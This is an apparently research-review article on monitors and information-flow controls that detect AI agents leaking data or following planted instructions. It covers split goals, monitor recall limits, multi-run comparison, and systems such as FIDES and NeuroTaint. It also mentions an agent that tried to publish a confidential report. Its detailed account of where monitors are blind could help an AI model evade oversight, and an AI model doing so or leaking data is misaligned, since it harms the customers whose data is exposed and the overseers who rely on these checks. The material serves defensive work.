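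A monitor's prompt can require the same step, as StepGuard's does. This should help most when an obscure command has a harmful effect. It will help less with a disguised leak, because "sends a customer a renewal notice" may accurately describe the visible action.

### Long transcripts

A monitor that reads the whole session can still miss the important detail, which may be a single line among thousands. It has to detect that line and keep track of why it matters. Anthropic suspects that auto mode's classifier did better without the agent's messages and tool outputs partly because a shorter transcript is easier to read.

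Moderate amounts of irrelevant material only slightly reduce detection. When Pramod and colleagues inserted unrelated harmless requests between the parts of a split goal, recall fell by one to five percentage points, depending on the monitor.

A monitor can shorten the material it scores by calling the model twice. The first call selects at least five quotes that bear on whether the agent is behaving suspiciously. The second call reads only those quotes and the user's first message before giving the score, so it cannot recover a decisive line that the first call left out. With Gemma 4, this method caught slightly fewer split goals than reading the full conversation, but caught more of them in time. With Qwen3.6, its recall was 86%, compared with 95% for the monitor that read everything and rated the action.

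A monitor can also keep a running record of suspicious signs. Pramod and colleagues cite work by Hills and colleagues (2026) on harm that an agent spreads over many separate code changes. A monitor that tracked the build-up of suspicious signs caught it, but monitors that were only given more history did not. At the insurance firm, such a monitor could note each time the office agent opened a file that its task did not require, then check those notes before the agent's next message went out.

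A running record could also save money, because the monitor wouldn't have to reread the whole conversation at every step. With rereading, a session twice as long requires the monitor to process about four times as much text, if the messages are of similar length.

### Where stronger models help

Larger models are better at some parts of monitoring. Pramod and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3.5. Each model read the whole conversation and rated the agent's current action.

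| Parameters | Planted instructions caught | Split goals caught | Split goals caught in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 46.3% | 77.9% | 46.9% |
| 4 billion | 72.9% | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| 9 billion | 87.8% | 92.6% | 48.4% |
| 27 billion | 99.8% | 94.9% | 52.0% |

Model size made the most difference for planted instructions, where the largest model caught nearly all of them. Larger models also caught more split goals, but size hardly affected when they raised flags. A larger model also did not make up for missing context, since the 4-billion-parameter model caught 89.5% of split goals when it read the whole conversation, while the 27-billion-parameter model caught 83.6% when it read a single message.

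The gains from size also varied between Zheng and colleagues' benchmarks. On R-Judge, a collection of agent sessions with several turns, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters was right 70.0% of the time and a newer one with 397 billion was right 90.2% of the time. On ATBench, which contains longer tasks, the same two models scored 57.0% and 63.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 65.9%. StepGuard, which has only 4 billion parameters but specialised training, scored 71.2%.

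Specialised training can also replace missed detections with false alarms. In a separate comparison, the ordinary 4-billion-parameter Qwen model correctly allowed 98.9% of safe cases but caught only 22.2% of unsafe ones. AgentDoG, a monitor built on a model of the same family and size by a team that overlaps with StepGuard's, caught 98.8% of unsafe cases but allowed only 26.5% of safe ones.

Pramod and colleagues tested four monitor prompts with and without an instruction to reason step by step, and found mixed effects. They measured how often the monitor scored a randomly chosen harmful session above a harmless one. With Gemma 4, reasoning raised this rate by 1.3 to 3.6 percentage points, but the model wrote 49 to 80 times as much text. With Qwen3.6, reasoning lowered the rate slightly for every prompt.

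Giving a monitor better information can improve detection where a better model might not. Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, insert synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it rules for handling data and more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all attacks, including those Anthropic had seen, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so neither figure estimates the miss rate in ordinary use.

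## Why one action or transcript may not contain the evidence of a leak

Some leaks cannot be detected from the transcript, the record of what the agent read and did in a session, so giving the monitor better instructions or a stronger model would not help. Pandey and colleagues give the example of a scheduling assistant.

Suppose a clerk at the insurance firm asks the office agent to find a time for a visiting broker to see the manager. The agent can read the manager's calendar and is allowed to reveal which hours are free, but not why the others are taken. Nine o'clock is taken, and the agent offers ten, which is free. Its message gives no reasons, and it has used only permitted tools.

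Suppose an agent that schedules a manager's meetings offers ten o'clock when the nine o'clock entry in the manager's calendar is an ordinary meeting, but eleven when it is a confidential interview. Anyone who knows this pattern can tell from the offer whether the manager is interviewing somebody. The message leaks only if the agent would have offered a different time if the entry had been different. Unless the agent writes down its reasons, the transcript shows only the time it offered.

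### Rules about more than one run

Security researchers call the missing guarantee noninterference. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, traces it to Goguen and Meseguer (1982), who required that an observer without clearance see exactly what they would have seen if the person with clearance had done nothing. For an agent, this means changing the secret must not change what an outsider receives.

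*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) explains why a single run can't show whether a system satisfies noninterference, the rule that secrets must not affect public output. Some security rules apply to each run separately. For example, a monitor can enforce a ban on writing to the network after reading a file by stopping the first such write. But under noninterference, whether one run is acceptable depends on what the system does in other runs. A program that always prints a secret bit and a program that prints the result of a coin toss can both print a 1, though only the first leaks the secret. Clarkson and Schneider call a rule about a system's whole set of runs a hyperproperty. If two runs are always enough to prove a violation, the rule is a "2-safety" hyperproperty.

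Strict noninterference would stop the office agent from working, since a renewal notice has to depend on the customer's record. Pandey and colleagues therefore define a leak relative to what the agent is authorised to use. Two runs with the same request and the same authorised information must disclose the same things, apart from differences the policy ignores, such as wording. In the calendar case, the authorised information is the list of free hours. The policy covers the hours offered, any reason given, the level of detail and the recipient.

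The team used this definition to prove that a monitor cannot catch any leak of this kind if it reads one run at a time and never flags an acceptable run. A run always agrees with itself, so no single run can break the rule, and such a monitor would therefore never flag anything.

The team also tested nine language models as judges, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on ten versions of the calendar case with three repetitions each. When they judged one action at a time, eight of the models never blocked a leaking run. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked three of 30 leaking runs and one of 30 harmless ones. All nine blocked an openly unauthorised e-mail every time, so the misses were not simply due to leniency. When the models saw both runs together, eight flagged the leak in all 30 cases and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17. These counts do not show how often the models would flag a harmless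 pair.

### A ceiling on recall

In practice, people who run monitors tolerate some false alarms, and many leaks leave a partial trace. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) uses a classical statistical bound to calculate how well any monitor could do in such cases.

Let P₀(t) be the probability that a clean system produces transcript t, and P₁(t) the probability that a leaking system produces it. The total variation distance, TV, measures how far the two differ:

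TV = ½ Σ |P₁(t) − P₀(t)|

The sum runs over all possible transcripts. TV is 0 if clean and leaking systems produce each transcript with the same probability, and 1 if they never produce the same transcript.

Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates: the share of leaking runs that a monitor flags and the share of clean runs that it allows. A monitor that guesses, or always gives the same answer, scores 50%. Xu's bound is:

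balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV

To prove it, consider the set of transcripts that a monitor flags. Its recall is the probability that a leaking run falls in that set, and its false-alarm rate is the probability that a clean run does. The difference between the two rates is largest when the set contains exactly the transcripts that are more common in leaking runs. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so the leaking system's excess on those transcripts equals its shortage on all the others. The largest possible difference is therefore half the sum of all the differences, which is TV. A monitor that decides partly at random averages over several such sets, so it cannot do better. This gives a limit that a monitor's builder can use directly:

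recall ≤ false-alarm rate + TV

Balanced accuracy equals ½ + ½ (recall − false-alarm rate), so the bound on it follows.

If TV is 0.10 and the firm accepts false alarms on 1% of clean runs, no monitor can catch more than 11% of leaks. Accepting false alarms on 10% of clean runs would raise that limit only to 20%.

A monitor can get close to the ceiling if the evidence is concentrated in a few transcripts. Suppose one leaking run in ten contains a detail that never appears in clean runs, and the rest look exactly like clean runs. TV is then 0.10. A monitor that flags every run with the detail and a random 1% of the others catches 10.9% of leaks.

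Evidence spread thinly over many transcripts is much less useful to a monitor that judges each transcript separately. Suppose a clean scheduling agent offers ten o'clock half the time and eleven the other half, while a leaking one offers ten 60% of the time. The total variation distance (TV) between their offers is again 0.10. But to keep false alarms at 1%, the monitor can flag only one in fifty offers of ten o'clock, so its recall is 1.2%.

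The ceiling depends on what the monitor reads. Removing material from the transcript can lower TV but never raise it. For example, Claude Code's classifier misses any sign of a leak that appears only in the tool outputs Anthropic removes from its input.

### What nine models did with the evidence

To compare monitors with this ceiling, Xu needed test cases with a known TV. The tests imitate a service that many customers share. A user asks for a personal detail, the assistant states a value, and the monitor must decide whether the value belongs to that user or leaked from another customer. The tests cover 40 kinds of detail, or domains, each with four interchangeable values.

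For each case, Xu drew two values at random and tossed a coin to decide which belonged to the user. This makes every value equally likely in clean and leaking transcripts, so TV is exactly 0. The hand-written values in an earlier version had accidentally contained clues. To add a known amount of evidence, Xu replaced a share of the leaked values, equal to TV, with values of the wrong kind, such as a blood group given as a delivery address.

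Xu tested nine models, from the small Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. When TV was 0, all nine performed at chance, which is the best any monitor could do in that case. When every leak contained a value of the wrong kind, a 20-line program that looked up the value in a list scored 100%, while the models averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%.

In a control test, the leaked value was of the right kind but came from a set that Xu had reserved for leaks. This made clean and leaking transcripts completely different, although only someone who knew which values were reserved could tell them apart.

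| Leaked value | TV | Best possible score | 20-line program | Average of the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable from the user's own | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50.6% |
| Right kind, but reserved for leaks | 1 | 100% | 50.0% | 49.8% |
| Wrong kind | 1 | 100% | 100% | 60.9% |

The rows show different reasons why a monitor can miss a leak. If the transcript contains no sign of the leak, no monitor can catch it without more evidence. If the transcript contains a sign but the monitor lacks the fact needed to recognise it, such as the end date of the collection agency's contract, someone has to supply that fact. In the last row, the monitor has all the information it needs but fails to use it.

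Better instructions reduced this last kind of failure. Xu added a rule telling the monitor to check whether the stated value was the right kind for the requested detail. The average for seven of the models rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, which closed 61% of the gap to a perfect score. When TV was 0, the same rule made no real difference (50.3% without it, 49.2% with it), as the bound requires.

Xu found no link between a model's general capability and its score, but nine models are too few to rule out a moderate one. The models are also older than those companies now use. When asked for a plain verdict, each could write at most 40 tokens (word fragments), which left almost no room for reasoning. A newer model with room to reason might notice the blood group without help, but it would still score 50% when TV was 0.

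### A second run and a rule for comparing it

A monitor can obtain evidence missing from the transcript by rerunning the request with a different secret. In Xu's tests, only the other customer's data differed between the two runs. If the assistant's answer changed, it depended on data that should not have affected it.

In a separate test, Xu examined whether monitors needed the second run or only a clear rule for using it. The rule was to block the response if the stated value differed between the runs and to approve it otherwise. Monitors that saw only one transcript had to imagine the second run and apply the rule to it. Another group saw the user's true value, taken from storage, instead of a second run.

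| What the monitor saw | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One transcript | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| Two actual runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One transcript and the user's true value | 68.2% | 100.0% |

The scores are average balanced accuracies, and the last row covers six models. Imagining a second run did not help. The imagined value matched the real one only 1.2% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess among the four values. Most often, the model repeated the value it had already seen. When Xu let the models answer that they could not verify a case, they gave that answer for only 12.6% of the cases that were impossible to verify.

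Even with the right evidence, the models needed the rule. One model scored 49% when given the user's true value without the rule, but all six scored 100% when given both.

When a trusted record of the correct answer exists, looking it up takes less compute and is more accurate than a second run. For example, a monitor could check a renewal date against the firm's database. The calendar case has no such record because both ten and eleven o'clock are correct.

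### The cost of comparing

Language models rarely word an answer the same way twice, so even two runs without a leak usually differ. A monitor therefore has to distinguish the differences that matter from those that don't. When Xu let the assistant reword its answers freely and told the monitor to compare only the stated value, balanced accuracy was 88.4% with two runs, 99.3% with four and 99.8% with eight. The monitor missed some leaks with two runs because each run drew the other customer's value at random from four possible values, so a leaked value was the same in both runs a quarter of the time.

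This comparison works if the monitor knows where a leak will appear. Xu then added a second detail that the responses mentioned in passing and that could also leak. A narrow comparison checked only the requested value, while a broad one treated any difference as a leak.

| Comparison | Leaks in the requested value caught | Leaks in the other detail caught | Clean traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
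| Narrow | 99.7% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Broad | 100.0% | 90.4% | 75.7% |

The narrow comparison missed 98.6% of the leaks outside the value it watched. The broad one caught most of them, but it also stopped three-quarters of legitimate messages, which would make it unusable for any firm. GPT-4o applied the broad rule less literally than the other models, so it flagged 6% of clean traffic but caught 40% of the leaks in the other detail.

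The problem gets worse as messages contain more details. Suppose a message contains 20 details, and each has an independent 10% chance of changing between two clean runs. A monitor that compared all 20 would flag 88% of clean messages, because the chance that at least one detail changes is 1 − 0.9²⁰. If a leak is equally likely to appear in any of the details, then by Xu's formula, comparing nine or ten of them gives the highest balanced accuracy, which is still only about 59%.

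Comparing the meaning of answers instead of their wording helps, because the meaning of a clean answer changes less often. Dong and colleagues tested whether a customer's income influenced the product offers that two DeepSeek models drafted, although the policy prohibited using income. All 120 pairs of drafts with the same income differed, mostly in their wording, so the differences in 58 of the 60 pairs with different incomes did not show a leak. The product tier, the field that mattered, was "standard" in every draft.

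The team also checked that their test could detect an influence. When they allowed the models to choose the tier by income, the tier followed income in all 30 drafts. Without the same-income pairs, the team might have reported a leak that did not exist. Pandey and colleagues initially made that mistake in a test of Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their software counted a chance difference in wording as a leak, although the model had offered the same hours in both conditions.

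If the secret only changes the probability of an answer, as with the agent that offers ten o'clock 60% of the time, comparing two runs proves little. The monitor has to estimate how often each answer occurs. Xu shows that the number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the change in probability, so detecting a change half as large takes about four times as many runs.

### From one field to long agent tasks

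The ceiling on recall applies to transcripts of any length, but nobody knows how high it is for real agents, because measuring TV would require knowing how often clean and leaking agents produce each possible transcript. A long session might contain more evidence than Xu's short exchanges, such as a file that the agent opened for no good reason, so Xu's 60.9% doesn't predict how well a monitor would do on an office agent's work.

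Xu tested longer sessions, with tool calls and 2 to 64 turns, but the sessions were synthetic and the leak was still in one stated value. Monitors given a single transcript stayed at chance at every length because the added turns contained no evidence. Monitors given two runs and the comparison rule averaged 86.3% at 16 turns. Five of the seven models held steady or improved as sessions got longer, while the other two lost up to 39 percentage points.

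Xu also repeated the test with output from a real production server fault that delivered one customer's data to another. Monitors scored 51.0% with one transcript and 92.6% with two runs and the rule. The method therefore worked on a real fault, although this leak was also in a single value.

Whole agent sessions are much harder to compare. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents. Repeated runs of the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of the text, even at the models' most predictable setting. In one pair, the text was identical for 93 tokens, then one agent planned to "search for" a piece of code and the other planned to "check" the source. The agents used different commands, and only one completed the task. If someone had changed a secret between those two runs, that change would have looked like the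 cause of the difference.

One solution is to rerun a single step, as *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does. It keeps the recorded history fixed, weakens any instructions in the outside text the agent has read, and asks the agent for its next action again. If the proposed tool call disappears, the outside text probably caused it. This roughly doubles the agent's token use. The system also has to tolerate small differences between calls, because requiring an exact match would block too many legitimate ones.

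*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead hides the user's request and keeps the tool outputs. If the agent still makes the same call, the call did not depend on that request. This also costs about twice as much as running the agent alone, and it raised false alarms on 9.28% of harmless tasks with GPT-4o. For e-mails, the system compares the recipients but not the contents, so it would not detect a secret that changed only the text of a message.

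Both systems test whether planted instructions caused an action. A similar replay could test for leaks by changing the secret and checking whether the outgoing message changes. But if the replay kept the earlier steps fixed, it would preserve any effect the secret had on them. If the office agent had already drawn up its list of times with the interview in mind, replaying only the final e-mail would miss the leak. Replaying the whole session would include that step, but also the random differences that Bjarnason and colleagues found.

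A replay also needs a safe place to run. *ReplayRCA* (2026) describes a system that diagnoses agents' failures by changing one action and letting the agent continue from there. The system runs five continuations with the original action and five with the replacement. It needs a simulated environment that always responds the same way to the same action, so that software can restore the exact state before the changed action. The office agent works with a live database and real recipients. To replay its work, the firm would need a copy of the database and a mail system that doesn't deliver messages.

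None of the six published defences that Pandey and colleagues reviewed compares runs. They suggest comparing runs offline, as an audit, to avoid delaying every message. In their audit of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the corrected analysis found no leak in 80 scheduling sessions, which puts the true rate below 3.7% with 95% confidence. Leaks like the one in the calendar case may therefore be rare in capable models that nobody is attacking, at least on simple tasks.

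A firm can also prevent such leaks without detecting them, by having the agent write its offer in a separate run that receives only the list of free hours. The reason for a busy hour then cannot affect the offer. This requires an extra run, and the agent can no longer use the hidden information even where it would have helped.

Many leaks are easier to detect than the one in the calendar case, because the agent copies or rewords the protected data itself. When an agent reads a customer's diagnosis in a record and puts it in an e-mail, both steps occur in the same session. A monitor can look for the connection between them without running anything twice.

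## How monitors can follow data across several permitted steps

A monitor needs a memory to connect an e-mail with a record that the agent read ten steps earlier. *NEXUS* (2026) tested one monitor with and without memory on 120 sessions. In one session, the agent read a sensitive file, summarised it and then sent the contents to an outside web address. Without memory, the monitor judged each step alone and allowed the last one because a plain network request broke no rule. With memory, it also kept a list of the sensitive items the session had exposed, and it flagged that step. Across all the sessions, the monitor missed every critical step without memory and caught every one with it. The monitor had rules for the four patterns of misuse that the sessions covered, so the perfect score is weak evidence that it would catch leaks nobody had anticipated.

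A list of exposed items is too crude for the office agent, which reads customer records and sends messages all day. Its monitor has to identify which records a message draws on and how the firm allows that data to be used.

### A record of where each file came from

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* describes a monitor that uses a graph to follow data across steps. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the totals to the outside auditor. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent later asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool is permitted and the auditor is an approved recipient, so a monitor can detect the problem only if it has a record that the file contains raw invoice rows and that the user said to send only totals.

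After each tool call, trusted software records the operation, its actual arguments, the files involved and the effects. It ignores the agent's own account of what it did. From these records, the monitor updates a graph whose links mean "derived from", "copied to" or "granted access to". A new file inherits the ancestry of every input the monitor observed:

ancestry(new file) ⊇ ancestry(input 1) ∪ … ∪ ancestry(input k)

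The monitor treats every input as one the agent might have copied from, without checking whether the agent did, so a sensitive source always stays in the record.

Before an action with outside consequences, the monitor works out the combined effect of the steps, such as sending the auditor a file derived from raw invoice rows. It compares this effect with the user's restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the record is incomplete, "unknown". In the tests, a gate blocked the action if the result was "violation" or "unknown".

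Two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, were each tested in 120 malicious runs. The gate reduced the number of runs with unauthorised actions from 52 to 6 for Llama and from 58 to 7 for Qwen. It also stopped each model from completing four harmless tasks that it had completed without the gate, out of 104 for Llama and 110 for Qwen.

A separate test used scripted cases, including 80 violations that were visible only when combined with earlier steps. The team also removed parts of the monitor to see what each contributed. The last column comes from the Llama runs.

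| Monitor | Combined violations flagged (of 80) | False alerts (of 120) | Runs that still did harm (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 69 | 5 | 6 |
| Without links between files | 48 | 6 | 18 |
| Without accumulated history | 16 | 3 | 31 |
| Without the user's restriction | 30 | 15 | 27 |
| With parts of the record missing | 51 | 8 | 8 |

History made the largest difference, but the restriction mattered nearly as much. Without the restriction, the monitor could only warn about sensitive actions in general, so it missed more than half of the violations and raised three times as many false alerts. When parts of the record were missing, agents completed only 76.7% of harmless tasks because the gate blocked every unknown.

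The 80 violations were variants of 16 templates, so they are not 80 independent tests. An attack strategy designed to evade the monitor lowered the number of violations it caught from 69 to 60. Checks took a median of 24 milliseconds and needed no language model, so the method is fast enough to run before every message.

### What reviewers approved

The monitor can also pass its evidence to a person. The team asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 actions each, half of them unsafe. One group saw a conventional prompt and approved 66 of 120 unsafe actions. A second group saw the user's restriction and a full log in time order, and approved 39. A third group saw the same facts as the second, plus one sentence stating the combined effect, and approved 29.

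Reviewers still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions. The improvement over the plain log could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 more. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with each display. The paper suggests that one sentence may be too short to convey such a chain.

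The screen showed the effect but didn't label it a violation, so reviewers had to compare it with the restriction themselves. The paper proposes that the gate block actions it can determine are violations and send people only the cases it can't determine, with a note of what evidence is missing.

### Labels that state who may read the data

A record of ancestry shows where data came from. Information-flow control, a much older technique, also attaches a label that states where the data may go. Software labels data at its source, combines labels when data mixes, and checks the resulting label before the data leaves the system.

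Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, applied the technique to agents in a system called FIDES. A confidentiality label in FIDES is the set of people who may read the data. Text that draws on two sources may go only to people who could read both, so labels combine by intersection. In its simplest form, the rule has three parts:

readers(model output) = readers(item 1) ∩ … ∩ readers(item n), over everything in the model's context

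readers(tool result) = readers(call) ∩ readers(arguments) ∩ readers(data the tool reads)

send a message only if recipients ⊆ readers(message)

Suppose a clerk asks the office's AI agent to tell a customer when her policy renews and then to deal with the collection agency. The firm and the agency keep their contract confidential.

| Step | Readers of the new data | Readers of the agent's context | Verdict |
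|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The clerk makes the request | Everyone | Everyone | – |
| 2. The agent reads the customer's record | Staff, customer | Staff, customer | – |
| 3. It e-mails the customer her renewal date | – | Staff, customer | Allow |
| 4. It reads the agency's contract | Staff, agency | Staff | – |
| 5. It e-mails the agency a reworded note about the customer's illness | – | Staff | Block |
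| 6. It e-mails the customer a corrected renewal date | – | Staff | Block |

Fingerprints miss leaks like the one in step 5. Rewording the note doesn't get it past the check, because the label depends on everything the model has read, whatever words it chooses. The check also doesn't have to judge whether the note sounds medical.

Step 6 shows the drawback of this method. The corrected date has nothing to do with the agency's contract, but the model read the contract before writing the message, so the customer is no longer a permitted reader.

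FIDES also labels data by trust. Anything that draws on an untrusted source, such as an incoming e-mail, is labelled untrusted too, and a policy can forbid consequential actions based on it. The trust label is the main defence against planted instructions, while the list of readers limits what a successful attack can leak.

### When data passes through a language model

Conventional taint tracking follows a value as a program copies it from one place in memory to another. This doesn't work for a language model, which can summarise a diagnosis, translate it, or act on it without repeating a word. FIDES therefore treats every output as influenced by every input, which is safe but produces verdicts like the one in step 6.

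FIDES can avoid some of them by keeping data away from the model. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the current context, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can still call the mail tool to send the variable's contents, and the check then uses the variable's own label. In step 4, for example, FIDES would store the contract in a variable, so the agent could still write to the customer afterwards.

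Some tasks require reading the hidden data. A second model with no access to tools can answer a question about it, and the system stores the answer in a new variable with the combined label. If the system restricts the answer to yes or no, the answer reveals at most one bit, so a firm might decide to release it. The office agent could learn whether a customer owes money without reading the rest of the account.

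Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. With its policies switched on, none of the planted instructions achieved a real success. The policies also stopped harmless work, as the share of tasks completed without any attack shows:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
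| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with variables and checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding data recovered much of the loss except in travel tasks, where the checks seldom interfered and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. In this test, the system created variables only for untrusted data, not for confidential data. The figures therefore do not measure how much useful work an agent could do if its monitor hid confidential data the same way.

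### Leaks through choices

FIDES guarantees that protected data does not flow directly to the wrong reader. But an outsider who can see which tools an agent calls, and in what order, may still infer something about the data that influenced those choices. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would practically forbid the agent from writing anything public after reading anything secret.

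In the calendar case from the previous section, if the model has read the manager's calendar, its offer of ten o'clock carries the calendar's label. A check at the exit would then stop the message to the broker, whether or not the interview had influenced the offer. This agrees with Pandey and colleagues' proof that a monitor reading one run at a time can catch such a leak only if it also flags acceptable runs. To get any meetings booked, the firm would have to exempt offers of free hours from the check, and the exemption would let the leak through.

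### Searching for traces afterwards

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a system that audits an agent's log after the session to try to establish what information actually reached a message, whereas labels record what could have reached it. NeuroTaint was built to trace untrusted outside text into sensitive tool calls. A leak moves data in the opposite direction, but tracing it also requires following information through a model.

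For each sensitive call, NeuroTaint collects the sources that could have reached it. It then looks for a marker it planted in the source, for shared strings, and for similar meaning, both in the whole source and in short pieces of it. If it finds none of these, it uses a language model to judge whether the agent would have made the same call if the source had contained nothing relevant.

The team built 400 test scenarios in 20 agent frameworks, half of them with a real flow from source to tool. They compared NeuroTaint with a FIDES-style tracker that treats a path from a labelled source to a sensitive tool as evidence of a flow. Leaving out three borderline cases, the results by type of flow were:

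| How the source reached the tool call | Cases | Found by NeuroTaint | Found by the FIDES-style tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied text or a planted marker | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| Scattered fragments of a long source | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Rewording over several steps | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Influence on the choice of action, with no text carried over | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Storage and reuse across sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
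| A source marked as trusted or not labelled | 10 | 10 | 1 |

Rewording caused most of NeuroTaint's misses. After several paraphrases, too little of the original meaning remained for its similarity test to detect.

NeuroTaint raised 16 false alarms in the 200 scenarios without a flow, compared with 106 for the FIDES-style tracker. But 14 of the 16 came from scenarios in which the agent's output merely shared a topic with the source, and NeuroTaint flagged every scenario of that kind. Nearly everything the office agent writes is about insurance, so NeuroTaint's false-alarm rate for that agent could be far higher than the overall 8%.

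The comparison may also understate how well labels can work. The FIDES-style tracker raised no flags in four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. This suggests that it failed to recognise those frameworks' tools, a problem that better labelling could fix.

Cai and colleagues also added an LLM judge as a second stage to review the 203 flows that NeuroTaint had flagged. They instructed it to assume that each flow was real and decide only whether to block the action. Claude Opus 4.6 dismissed all 16 false alarms and kept 179 of the 187 real flows. GPT-4.1-mini also dismissed all the false alarms but kept only 126 real flows. A capable judge can therefore remove a tracker's false alarms while losing few real flows. It is unknown how well the same judge would have done without the tracker, but the evidence on judges that see only isolated subtasks gives little reason to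 expect that it would have done well.

### Labels that spread

As step 6 showed, a label that only becomes stricter will eventually block ordinary work. Security researchers call this label creep. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated it in teams of agents that shared tasks of up to 20 tool calls. The simulation, which used no language models, measured the share of calls that either introduced a sensitive label or ran in a context that already had one.

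Splitting the work among more agents lowered that share, because each agent's context collected fewer labels. Concentrating the sensitive tools in a few agents also helped. At the insurance firm, one agent might handle medical claims while another sends renewal notices and never opens the claims. Direct connections between agents worked better than a coordinator, whose context picked up the label of every message it relayed. But adding agents and connections also gives a monitor more channels to watch.

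Even the best arrangement left many harmless calls under a sensitive label. Gregory and colleagues conclude that system design cannot solve the problem without declassification, which means releasing restricted data under an explicit rule. The insurance firm could write a rule that always lets the agent send a renewal date to the policyholder, whatever else the agent has read. That would fix step 6, but it would also create a channel that the labels don't control, so the rule has to specify the field, its format and the recipient tightly enough that no other data can be sent.

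### Files and commands without labels

A tracker works only if it detects every data source, which is hard with coding agents because one shell command can start programs that open files not named in the command. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) handles this by observing what a command does instead of predicting it from the command's text.

Flowsh runs each command in a sandbox and records every file it opens. It combines the labels of those files with the label of the agent's context and stores the result with any file the command writes. A relay checks each network request against the current label before sending it. *Tether* (2026) describes a similar monitor that traces commands as they run, so an agent cannot remove a secret's label by moving the secret through temporary files.

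Most files have no label when such a system is first installed. Flowsh gives them a default, which in the sample configuration is "untrusted, readable only by the user". It also treats opening a file as reading all of it. Both choices are cautious and cause unnecessary requests for approval.

Even so, Flowsh requested far fewer approvals than a loosely restricted sandbox that had to ask about every action it could not guarantee was safe. Per completed task, it made 5.8 times fewer requests on office-type work and 22.5 times fewer on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. But agents' task completion rates were 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points lower, respectively.

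Flowsh assigns one label to each network destination, so it cannot tell one account on github.com from another. Claude Code's list of approved domains has the same weakness.

### Policies that somebody has to write

A monitor that labels data still needs a policy for which flows to allow. The sample policy in Flowsh allows a request if the recipient may read the data, or if everything the agent has read is trusted. The second condition assumes that an agent nobody has manipulated sends data on purpose. This protects reasonably well against planted instructions, but not against overeager agents or honest mistakes. Under this policy, an agent that had read only trusted files could publish a confidential report on a public site, much as Claude tried to do at Anthropic. A firm worried about such cases has to require every time that the recipient may read the data, and accept more interruptions.

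Someone also has to label the data. Costa and colleagues could use an e-mail's sender and recipients to infer who may read it, but a customer database has no comparable list. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) adds that developers usually write rules that span several steps as custom code for each application, which makes the rules hard to audit or reuse.

Labels can also go out of date. If the label on the file of late accounts lists the collection agency as a permitted reader, a tracker will keep allowing the transfer after the agency's contract ends. Someone would also have to correct the label on every old copy of the file. The label could instead name a role, such as "current collection agency", and the monitor could look up who holds that role before each transfer.

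### Leaks that span several sessions

Suppose the office agent summarises a medical claim on Monday and saves the summary in its notes. On Thursday, in a new session, it uses those notes to write to a broker. Thursday's log contains no protected record, so a tracker that discards its labels at the end of each session has nothing to check. The FIDES-style tracker's score of 5 out of 30 on flows across sessions or agents reflects this problem.

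*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) keeps the labels with the stored data. For each request, a model writes a complete plan before any tool runs, using a small language with tool calls, branches and loops. Software works out the label of every step and rejects the whole plan if any step would break a policy. After a successful run, SPA stores each result with its label and a description of its contents. The model that plans a later request receives only the description. If the plan uses the stored result, SPA retrieves the value and its label during execution. On Thursday, the summary's label would still list the permitted readers of Monday's claim, so the check would stop the message to the broker.

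SPA can also track some leaks that occur through the agent's choices, because the plan spells out its branches. For example, when a plan tells the agent to e-mail the broker only if the customer has an open claim, the e-mail takes on the claim's label, even if its text never mentions the claim. SPA also checks the agent's replies to the user and blanks out forbidden items. LeanGuard checks only tool calls, so it had no defence against leaks in those replies.

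The checks also reduced the share of tasks that agents completed. On AgentDojo, agents completed 53.0% of tasks without the checks and 29.0% with them. On a version that splits each task into two to five requests, the share fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. Most rejected plans passed untrusted data to an action that required trusted data, which many legitimate tasks need to do. A policy that checked only confidentiality might block fewer legitimate tasks, but the tests did not measure it separately.

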